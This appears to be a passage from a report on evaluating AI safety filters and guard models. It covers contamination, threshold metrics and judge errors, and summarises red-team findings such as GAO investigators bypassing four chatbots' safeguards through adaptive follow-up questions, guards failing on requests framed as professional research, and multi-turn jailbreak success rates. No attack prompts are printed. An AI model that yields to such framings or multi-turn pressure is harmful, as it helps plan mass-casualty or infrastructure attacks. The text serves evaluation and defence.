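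The 38% shows how much models can disagree even when they all have the same list of categories. The method saves a lot of human work, but people labeled only the disputed samples, so they would miss any case where all three models agreed on a wrong answer. Having people also label a random sample of the accepted cases would show how often that happens. Benchmark builders also need to allow more than one label per case, since 35% of GuardZoo's unsafe samples contain several types of harm.

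Some requests will remain debatable however carefully people label them. Benchmark builders can group these separately and leave them out of the main score. Otherwise, two filters with different but defensible policies will appear to differ in accuracy.

### Keeping part of the test private

Once a benchmark is public, developers may train a filter on its contents, either deliberately or by collecting data from the same sources. A high score may then reflect memorized answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Benchmark builders usually guard against this by keeping some seeds unpublished and comparing the filter's results on the public and private parts.

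The variants of a seed must be all public or all private, because a public variant would reveal most of the content of the private ones. The same applies to conversations built from the same template. CRA-Bench kept its training and test conversations separate but built both from the same templates, so CRA-Net could memorise the templates.

#### Young's comparison of public and new prompts

Young tested ten guard models from Meta, Google, IBM and other developers on prompts from four public sources and on 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts present a request as academic research or company business. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young concludes that guard models may be overfitted to public benchmarks and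 that developers should judge them mainly by how well they generalise.

Young reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but the sizes listed for the five sources add up to 1,545. The error is in the harmless prompts, which add up to 610 rather than the stated 510. The reported accuracies match the smaller total. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B classified 97.3% of harmless and 21.8% of harmful prompts correctly, which gives its reported overall accuracy of 48.4% if there were 510 harmless prompts, but 51.6% if there were 610. One of the public sources probably contributed 100 fewer harmless prompts than listed.

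The mix of prompts matters much more than this slip. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that passes nearly everything will therefore be less accurate on the new prompts, even if it detects harm equally well in both sets.

Young reports enough totals to calculate the share of harmful prompts that each model caught in each set. Young doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each model passed, so the last column of the table gives ranges and the column before it is slightly uncertain. The table omits the tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard, for which Young lists no separate scores.

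| Guard model | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
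| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop comes almost entirely from a different mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. Qwen3Guard's drop reflects worse detection, as it caught nine in ten of the harmful public prompts but only about one in three of the new ones.

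The table also weakens the case for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Its detection rate fell little between the public and new prompts because it caught only half of the harmful public ones to begin with, so the small drop doesn't show that it is a good filter. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and passed 88% of harmless prompts overall, compared with 66% for the 3.2 model.

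The 3.2 guard model scored low partly because, in 11.1% of its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. Nemotron did this in 13.6% of its responses. When this happens, the surrounding software may find no verdict and let the message through. That is a more likely danger than the one Young raises, that these answers are a new source of harmful content, because in most systems the user never sees the guard model's output.

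Young also found that smaller models beat larger ones of the same family. Llama Guard 3 1B, for instance, had an accuracy of 59.9%, against 48.4% for the 8B version. But the smaller model got 36% of harmless prompts wrong, compared with 3% for the larger one. Since almost two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful, a model that blocks more of everything has an advantage in accuracy.

#### Contamination or a different kind of prompt

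Qwen3Guard's results are what one would expect if its developers had trained it on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in kind. Many public prompts openly ask for something harmful or use a well-known jailbreak, while most of the new ones give a plausible professional reason for the request. The ten models together made errors on 97% of the prompts with a business framing, compared with 9–28% across JailbreakBench's categories of plainly harmful requests.

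The models made errors on more than half of the prompts in two public collections of jailbreaks, one of which dates from 2022 and 2023, so public availability evidently doesn't guarantee a good score either.

Some of the new labels are also debatable. The "boundary cases" group includes a question about which household chemicals people should never mix. Young counts this group among the prompts that a filter should block, although the answer is ordinary safety advice. Another group includes a customer's request for a late refund after a death in the family. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but a guard model with a different policy could reasonably pass both prompts.

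Qwen3Guard's catch rate would still be low without these two groups of ten prompts. Even if it had caught none of those 20, it would have caught at most 49 of the remaining 115, or 43%. But some of the 47 prompts with a research framing are debatable too, such as a student's question about the psychology of romance scams. Separating the filter's mistakes from the test's would require reviewing the labels one by one.

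A filter can also do worse on new prompts even if it never trained on the old test items. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.997 on unseen prompts from the datasets it was trained on, but 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested the probe on it.

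The probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Most of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to get the label right. Another classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy. The gap also appeared in datasets that mixed malicious and harmless prompts, and standard remedies such as reweighting the training samples didn't close it.

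Fomin studied probes rather than guard models, so the results don't show why Qwen3Guard did badly, but they make contamination a less obvious explanation. A direct test would add new prompts in the same style as the public ones, labeled by the same annotators. If Qwen3Guard also did much worse on these than on the public prompts, contamination or overfitting to particular prompts would be the better explanation. If it did equally well on both, the better explanation would be the professional framings or the labels.

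Builders can already learn from Fomin's method by drawing the private part of a benchmark from different sources and writers, rather than at random from the same pool. A random private sample can show whether a filter has memorised particular items, but not whether it has learned patterns specific to one dataset.

### Fixed lists, human testers and adaptive tests

With the methods described so far, the builders write a fixed list of inputs before they see any of the filter's responses. Human testers and automated attackers can adjust each attempt based on the filter's last response. Fixed lists, human testers and automated attackers differ in the resources they require and in how much a good result proves.

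| | Fixed list | Human testers | Automated adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High to build, low to run | High every time | Moderate, rises with the number of attempts |
| Repeatability | Same inputs every time | Low, because people differ and learn | Partial, because the attacker's outputs vary |
| Meaning of a pass | The filter handles these inputs | These people found no way through in the time they had | This attacker found no way through within its limit |

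Of the three, only a fixed list can measure the effect of a single change precisely, because every filter receives the same pairs. It also takes little enough computing to run after every update. Young ran all ten guard models on one graphics processor. But passing is weak evidence that a filter can handle inputs outside the list, and that evidence gets weaker each time a developer uses the results to adjust the filter.

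Human testers can invent approaches that the builders didn't think of, but they are slow and their results are hard to reproduce. Anthropic's testers found one serious breach in its 2026 filter system, but another team with different skills might have found none or several. A report of such a test therefore needs to include who the testers were, how long they worked and what they knew about the system.

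Automated attackers fall in between, and their results depend heavily on how many attempts they get. If Jain and colleagues had stopped their contests after one round, the defenders would have looked almost perfect. To compare one such test with a later one, testers have to use the same attacking model, instructions and limit on attempts. Even then, the attacks will differ somewhat by chance.

Adaptive attackers have defeated defences that did well on fixed tests, including twelve recent ones that Fomin cites from Nasr and colleagues. An operator who expects deliberate attacks therefore can't rely on a fixed list of test inputs alone, though one may be enough to measure how a filter handles ordinary typos and long documents.

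When a human or automated attacker gets past the filter, the benchmark's builders can turn the successful attempt into a new seed, write a benign twin for it and add both to the fixed list. The twin helps them check whether the developers fixed the weakness by blocking anything that resembles the attack, which is often the quickest repair. Once the developers have trained the filter on the new seed, that seed can only show whether the old weakness has returned, so the builders need new cases to find out whether the filter has become more robust.

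## How a robustness benchmark scores the results

A benchmark run produces thousands of verdicts, which testers have to reduce to a few metrics. The table lists the main ones. A filter can do well on one metric and badly on another, so the choice of metric depends on what the operator needs to know.

| Question | Number that answers it | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm gets past the filter at an acceptable level of wrongful blocking? | Miss rate at a fixed false-positive rate | Harmful item |
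| Does changing the form of a request weaken the filter? | Difference in miss rate between the plain and altered versions | Matched pair |
| Can someone who keeps trying get through? | Success within *k* attempts | Test case |
| How early does the filter react? | Turns to detection | Session |
| What does the user obtain before it reacts? | Harm delivered before detection | Session |

A benchmark has to report the miss rates along with the difference between them, because a filter that already misses many plain requests may show little change.

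### How a high AUROC can hide a failing threshold

AUROC summarizes a filter's performance across every possible threshold, including ones that would block half of all harmless messages. An operator uses only one threshold, usually one that blocks few harmless messages. If every attack of a certain type scores higher than exactly 94% of harmless messages, the AUROC for that type is 0.94, which looks excellent. But if the operator sets the threshold to block the top-scoring 5% of harmless messages, the filter catches none of these attacks because they all score just below the threshold.

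*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a chatbot's internal activations, on four open-weight models and against 12 types of jailbreak. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for a type of attack that adds a string of characters to the request, but at a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts, it caught only 11% of these attacks. A threshold that raised the actual false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught all of them.

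The gap widens as the threshold gets stricter. On Llama-3, MTK had a mean AUROC of 0.962 across the 12 attack types. It caught an average of 74% of attacks when the threshold allowed 5% false positives, but 17% when it allowed 1%. At the 1% threshold, none of the four detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model.

Averages over attack types can also hide that a change improves detection of one type but worsens it for others. When the researchers added examples of the character-string attack to MTK's stored harmful prompts, its detection rate for that attack on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but its average for the other 11 types fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other types from 47% to 10% and didn't improve detection of the character-string attack. Testers therefore need to report results for each type separately.

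### Why misses and over-blocking belong side by side

A threshold chosen on one set of harmless messages may block a much larger share of another set, as GradSafe's did. Tehabsim and colleagues first set their thresholds to give 5% false positives on 200 harmless instructions from Dolly, a curated collection. On real user prompts from ToxicChat, MTK's false-positive rate was 12–27%, depending on the chatbot. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise the rate to about 9%, but not to 27%.

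The threshold that caused these extra false alarms also made the detector look much better at catching attacks. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 97% of attacks and blocked 24% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on real prompts, those figures fell to 57% and 5%. A tester who reported only misses would have recommended the Dolly threshold despite its false alarms. A benchmark has to measure the miss rate and false-positive rate at the same threshold, using harmless messages that resemble the traffic the filter will receive.

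A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) studied filters that compare texts by similarity. A strict threshold produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models, but on new harmless tasks it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also caught only one of 19 real problems, down from 11.

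The best threshold varies between sources of text. For Fomin's probes, it ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. It can also change when a company updates the chatbot's model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe's threshold as damaged if an update at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half. Fewer false positives can mean that scores have fallen for harmful and harmless text alike, so more harmful text now passes.

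### False alarms per session

Many filters check every turn, so a false-positive rate per turn understates how often they interrupt people. If each turn of a harmless session has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

To keep the false-alarm rate per 20-turn session at 1%, the operator needs a rate per turn *f* that satisfies 1 − (1 − *f*)²⁰ = 0.01. This makes *f* about 0.05%, or one false alarm in 2,000 turns.

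In practice, false alarms tend to cluster within sessions, because whatever triggers one is often still present in the next turn. Suppose 5% of harmless 20-turn sessions are about crime fiction and have a 20% chance of a false alarm at every turn, while the other sessions have none. The average rate is still 1% per turn, but only about 5% of sessions have a false alarm, instead of the 18% expected if alarms were independent. However, 99% of the crime fiction sessions have one. In general, an average rate of 1% per turn over 20 turns can affect anywhere from 1% of sessions, if the same ones trigger an alarm at every turn, to 20%, if none triggers more than one.

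The false-alarm rate per turn does not determine the rate per session, so testers should measure the session rate directly. They can record the highest score in each harmless session and set the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robotics study, uses this method to limit false alarms to 5% of successful runs. The limit holds only for new runs that resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so a chatbot's test sessions need to be as long as real ones.

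### Success within k attempts

The same arithmetic applies to someone who keeps trying to get past the filter. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, then

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A 5% chance per attempt becomes 64% over 20 attempts.

Differences between test cases usually lower this figure. If half the cases have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half can't succeed at all, the average is still 5%, but the success rate within 20 attempts is only 44%. Feedback can raise the figure, as it did in Jain and colleagues' contests. Testers therefore have to run the repeated attempts rather than calculate the result from a single-attempt rate.

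Success rates measured over different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and another on 31%. The first method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the second had only one. With 392 answers, even a 1% chance per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

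The researchers then sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, at a setting that makes answers more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. In an earlier study that used the same requests and about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88%, although with a different judge. Both figures probably exaggerate the danger, because many of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, were not really harmful.

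In another of their experiments, making the answers more random raised the success rate within 49 attempts, while the average rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at most settings. The added randomness gave many requests a small chance of success when they had almost none before. A single-attempt average would not show this change, so a benchmark should report success rates after one attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts.

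### How early the filter reacts

For a conversation filter, testers can count the turns from the start of the attack to the first alarm. Sessions that the filter never flags have no turn count, and leaving them out of the average favors filters that miss the difficult cases. Suppose filter A flags 20 of 100 harmful sessions, all at turn 1. Filter B flags the same 20 at turn 1 and another 60 at turn 5. A averages one turn and B averages four, though B is clearly the better filter. A fairer measure is the share of all harmful sessions flagged at or before each turn. At turn 1 this is 20% for both filters, and at turn 5 it is still 20% for A but 80% for B.

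A benchmark should also report the false-positive rate alongside detection speed, because a filter that flags every session at turn 1 would get the best possible speed score. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), another robotics study, reports how long before a failure the warning came, how many warnings each run produced and how long they lasted. A chatbot benchmark could report similar measures for its harmful sessions and their harmless twins.

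A block at turn 6 may come early enough in one session and too late in another, depending on what the user has already received. Testers therefore also need to score the answers given before the block. They can score a single answer on its own if it contains all the dangerous material, but a judge has to read the answers together when the harm is spread over several.

### ADVERSA's round-by-round scores

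*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, March 2026) scores how far a chatbot complies in each round of a conversation, while most tests record only success or failure. A plain refusal scores 1, a polite refusal that discusses the topic or offers alternatives scores 2, general information that nobody could act on scores 3, detailed and mostly usable help scores 4, and a complete, usable answer scores 5. Two failed attacks can therefore have quite different round-by-round scores.

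Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 70B to write adversarial prompts and used it to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model was tested on five harmful objectives, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each objective, making 15 conversations in total. The same three models served as judges and scored every answer independently, producing about 336 scores, or 112 per judge. An attack counted as successful if the median score was at least 4.

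The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, or 27%. Three attacks succeeded in the first round, and every judge scored them 5. In the fourth successful conversation, the judges scored the first answer 1, 2 and 1, and the second answer 4, 5 and 4. All the judges therefore agreed that the four attacks had succeeded. They disagreed mostly about whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect the success rate.

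Four unanimous verdicts are too few to show that the judges are reliable. If the judges agreed on only 47% of real successes, they would still have a 5% chance of agreeing on all four. The study had no human labels, so it could measure only whether the judges agreed with one another, not whether they were right. Each judge read only the latest answer, so it could miss harm that depended on earlier ones. Every model also judged its own answers and may have favoured them, but Owiredu-Ashley had too little data to test for this.

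Average scores stayed level or fell after the second round. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the models may have become firmer as they recognised the attack. But each conversation ended as soon as the attack succeeded, so the later averages excluded its high scores and would have fallen even if no model had changed its behaviour.

The attacker may have become weaker too. In preliminary runs of 30 rounds, it began to drop its objective after about 15 rounds and thanked the chatbot for its thoughtful insights. In the main test, it refused three times to write a prompt, always against Gemini. Testers need to record such failures separately so that they don't count as successful resistance by the chatbot.

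### Judges that count refusals as successes

A filter either blocks content or passes it, so its result is easy to record. Testing a complete assistant also requires a judge to decide whether an answer gave the tester what the policy prohibits, and the judge's mistakes affect the reported success rate.

The crudest automatic judge looks for a standard refusal phrase at the start of the answer and counts everything else as a successful attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that was asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent and instead warned parents to keep detergent away from them. This judge would count the warning as a successful attack because it contained no standard refusal phrase. Language models used as judges make similar mistakes. One accepted advice on investigating a hacked cryptocurrency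 wallet as an answer to a request about exploiting hacked devices.

Davis and colleagues used three small language models in turn as the judge, always with the same instructions. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6%, 10% or 88%, depending on the judge. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the attack's success, because the researchers reran the attack for each judge and the judge helped guide it. But the scoring errors were also substantial. Refusals should have scored 0 but averaged about 0.30 on StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring guide with a scale from 0 to 1.

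The researchers propose a different method. One model reads only the answer and writes down the request that the answer's useful content would satisfy. Another writes five similar but different requests. For each of these five, a third model decides whether it or the reconstructed request, if either, matches the original. The answer counts as a success only if the third model chooses the reconstruction in most of the comparisons.

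This nearly eliminated errors on refusals and narrowed the range for that attack to 36–48%. However, it missed many real successes, with an average error of 0.43 on full answers and 0.52 on incomplete ones. Davis and colleagues call the method conservative because it avoids exaggerating an attack's success. But when an operator is deciding whether a system is safe, underestimating an attack is more dangerous than exaggerating it.

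#### Repeated attempts and agreement between judges

Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge mistakes 5% of refusals for successes, and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will report at least one success in 20 attempts, even if the system refuses every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison of attacks, this one had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's errors.

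In the study, people labelled 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced sample, four automatic judges were right only slightly more often than chance. They may do better on answers in general, because people labelled only those that an earlier judge had scored as harmful. That excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The earlier judge's error rate is uncertain, because the paper gives the number of truly harmful answers as 1,437, or 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total.

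Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. This is another reason not to take the unanimous verdicts in *ADVERSA* as proof of accuracy.

Other tests have found much better judges. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 8B matched human reviewers on 92 of 97 answers. All five errors were safe answers that it counted as successful attacks. In *MultiBreak*, a version of Llama Guard also marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake much less often, but its overall agreement with people was lower. A judge's accuracy on one set of answers evidently doesn't carry over to another, so testers have to check it on answers from their own test.

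#### Wrong or useless answers

Judges can also differ because they apply different standards. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful and found that only three gave help someone could act on. The first standard measures whether the safeguard held, while the second comes closer to measuring how much danger resulted. Benchmark designers can use either standard but have to state which one they chose.

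#### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the true success rate is *a*, the judge recognises a share *c* of real successes, and it mistakes a share *e* of failures for successes, then the expected result is

reported success rate = c·a + e·(1 − a)

Suppose the true attack success rate is 2%, and the judge labels 90% of successes correctly but also labels 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, because failures are far more common than successes.

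The judge's errors can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate. The judge misses more successful attacks on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, respectively. Testers can check for this by having people label a random sample of the judge's positive and negative verdicts for each system and type of attack. Labelling only the positives, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, can't show how many successful attacks the judge missed.

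### How much a clean result proves

A filter that misses nothing in 100 trials may still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses a share *p* of such items, the chance of no misses in 100 independent trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

The true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

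The trials have to be independent. If the 100 inputs are ten rewordings of each of ten requests, and all versions of a request always get the same verdict, the test has only ten independent results and the upper limit is 26%. The same problem affects conversations, because neighbouring turns have much in common. Testers can deal with it by resampling, which means repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score each time to see how much it varies.

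Sheta and colleagues did this 2,000 times. Their best result with GradSafe was an AUROC of 0.81 on the human-written attacks, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.83. Even that setting caught only 51% of attacks when it flagged 10% of harmless conversations.

Confidence intervals account only for sampling error, not for wrong labels or new kinds of attack. In *ADVERSA*, attacks succeeded in four of 15 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 52% for the success rate. This range assumes that the judges were right and that results for other objectives would be similar.

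### A worked score sheet

Suppose testers evaluate a filter on 200 harmful requests and 200 matching harmless ones. They test each request in four versions: in plain wording, reworded, in plain wording with a harmless document attached, and spread over eight turns. The filter checks each question and answer along with the conversation so far. The testers set its threshold beforehand using separate data, and they count a conversation as blocked if the filter flags any turn. The brackets give 95% intervals.

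| Input | Harmful cases missed | Change from plain, in percentage points | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16, or 8% (5–13%) | – | 4, or 2% (1–5%) |
| Reworded | 34, or 17% (12–23%) | +9 (4 to 14) | 14, or 7% (4–11%) |
| With a document | 52, or 26% (20–32%) | +18 (12 to 24) | 3, or 1.5% (0.5–4%) |
| Over eight turns | 90, or 45% (38–52%) | +37 (30 to 44) | 12, or 6% (3–10%) |

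The third column uses the matched pairs. If *b* requests are missed only in the altered version and *c* only in the plain one, then for *n* pairs

change = (b − c) / n

standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Rewording made the filter miss 24 requests that it had caught in plain wording and catch 6 that it had missed. The miss rate therefore rose by 18/200, or 9 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 14 points.

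Rewording increased both kinds of error, so moving the threshold could reduce one only by increasing the other. When messages had documents attached, misses rose while false alarms stayed about level. A lower threshold for these messages might prevent some of the added misses, but the testers would have to try it on new cases.

The multi-turn miss rate understates how often users receive prohibited material, because the filter sometimes flags a conversation too late. People marked the first prohibited answer in each of the 200 harmful conversations. The filter missed 90 of these conversations and flagged the other 110, but in 44 of those it raised the flag after the marked answer. Users therefore received prohibited material in 134 of the 200 conversations, or 67% (60–73%).

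The testers can conclude that, for requests like these and at this threshold, all three changes make the filter miss more harmful requests, and spreading a request over several turns causes the most misses. The test doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed, because nobody adjusted the inputs in response to the filter. The share of ordinary messages the filter would block may also differ from 2%, because the harmless twins resemble harmful requests much more closely than most real messages do.

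## What tests of deployed assistants have found

Someone who tests a live chatbot sees only what appears on the screen, whereas a developer who tests a guard model knows its version and threshold and can record its verdict on every message. What appears on the screen depends on the filters, the model's trained refusals, the product's settings and the company's assessment of the account. This makes the result harder to interpret than a guard model's verdict, but it is closer to what the public cares about because people use the whole product.

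A live test describes one version of a product, and the company can replace the model or move a threshold the next day. Suppose two products each give harmful answers to 2% of harmful requests. In the first, the input filter lets through 4% of the requests and the model complies with half of those. In the second, the filter lets through half and the model complies with 4% of those. An outside tester can't tell the two apart. If both companies then switch to a model that complies with half of the harmful requests it receives, the first product's rate stays at 2%, but the second's rises to 25%.

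### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the companies. These were the four most used platforms as of April. GAO released the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the investigators used the consumer versions available at the time, which were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash.

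The investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electrical grid, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The report calls the platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which product gave which answers. It also withholds the prompts.

Safeguards on all four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators bypassed them every time, and in under 12 hours per platform they obtained information that GAO judged sufficient to plan an attack. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

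Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun*, an Albanian news report, says that the investigators' prepared questions produced nothing harmful, and that they got harmful answers by adapting follow-up questions to earlier replies. If that is right, a test using a fixed list of prompts would have found nothing harmful in any of the four products.

#### What counted as success

The investigators checked the information through research, site visits and expert interviews. They found the plans "largely viable", as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports, although some answers included inaccurate maps or a wrong date. They did not test every instruction or claim that a real attack would have succeeded.

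MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the testers put the plans together themselves, combining the platforms' responses with outside sources and their own experience. "Usable" is therefore partly a judgement about the finished plan, and it is unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot.

The attack success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per response or per test case. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh of GAO described one company's breakdown of more than 300 of the agency's prompts. About a third got harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses and concluded that three fell short of its policies. By OpenAI's count, the attack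 success rate was 0.9% per response, but it was 100% per test case because the investigators got what they were after.

It is unclear how three bad answers out of 325 could produce a usable plan. Those three may have contained most of the important information. The plan may also have drawn on many answers that OpenAI's policy allows, and a filter that checks each answer separately would have found little to block in those. OpenAI raised another possibility, arguing that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. GAO replied that its methodology gave more information on this, and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

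#### Safeguards that acted afterwards

A test of a guard model can't measure the action a company takes against an account. In one audit of deployed assistants, a company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors, according to IBTimes UK. Removing an answer doesn't help if the user has already read or copied it. A late suspension can still prevent further misuse, but a test that records only whether the account was suspended would count this one as a success, even though it came after the testing.

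### The companies' replies

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. Google said that the tests involved earlier models. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it had improved every layer of its technology, including training and moderation, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Outsiders can't repeat the tests to check these claims or GAO's findings, because the prompts weren't published. Withholding them was sensible, since publishing them would have given every reader a working method.

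OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It gave GPT-6 Astra the requests that had produced the 325 responses and reported that the newer model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It also said that Astra refused the prompts behind the three responses that OpenAI considered failures. Nobody outside the company has verified these results.

Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, a replay is an easier test than the original. The investigators probably wrote many of their requests in response to the older model's answers. Astra would have answered the early requests differently, and the investigators would then have changed the later ones. Because the replay keeps the prompts fixed, it can show that the old prompts no longer work, but not that the investigators would have failed.

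According to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026), which cites CBS News, Anthropic said that it couldn't verify GAO's results and asked for more detail so that it could reproduce them. It didn't dispute that a determined user can obtain dangerous content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It also said that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail. This is the usual argument for layering safeguards, but the combined layers failed in GAO's tests.

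Anthropic's main objection was that GAO had no baseline. The investigators didn't measure what a person could have found in the same time without a chatbot, so they couldn't calculate "uplift", the additional help the chatbot provides. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

This is a fair objection to one of GAO's claims. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. There was no comparison group, so "weeks or months" is an estimate. The objection is much weaker against the finding that the safeguards failed. If a company intends its product to refuse a request and the product complies, the safeguard has failed, even if the same facts are in a library.

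#### Too few trials to compare the products

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and didn't support comparisons among the platforms. Each platform faced only one scenario, so if one had resisted, it would have been unclear whether the product was safer or its scenario was harder to exploit.

A fair comparison would test every platform on both scenarios several times. Ten runs of each combination would mean 80 tests and, at up to 12 hours each, as much as 960 hours of work. The four trials do support the more limited conclusion that people could bypass the safeguards of all four products that spring, because one success is enough to show that a bypass is possible.

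### Cisco's tests of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, ran far more trials on a narrower target. They tested 15 closed models, whose weights aren't public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. The researchers also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 per model.

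The study tested the models through programming interfaces, not the consumer apps, and its stated scope excludes products with system prompts, content filters or other added controls. It therefore mainly tests trained refusals. Some companies may also screen traffic on these interfaces with filters that customers can't see, so a refusal in the data didn't necessarily come from the model.

The table shows seven of the 15 models. The single-turn rates are per prompt and the multi-turn rates are per attack.

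| Model | Attack success, single-turn | Attack success, multi-turn | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
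| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

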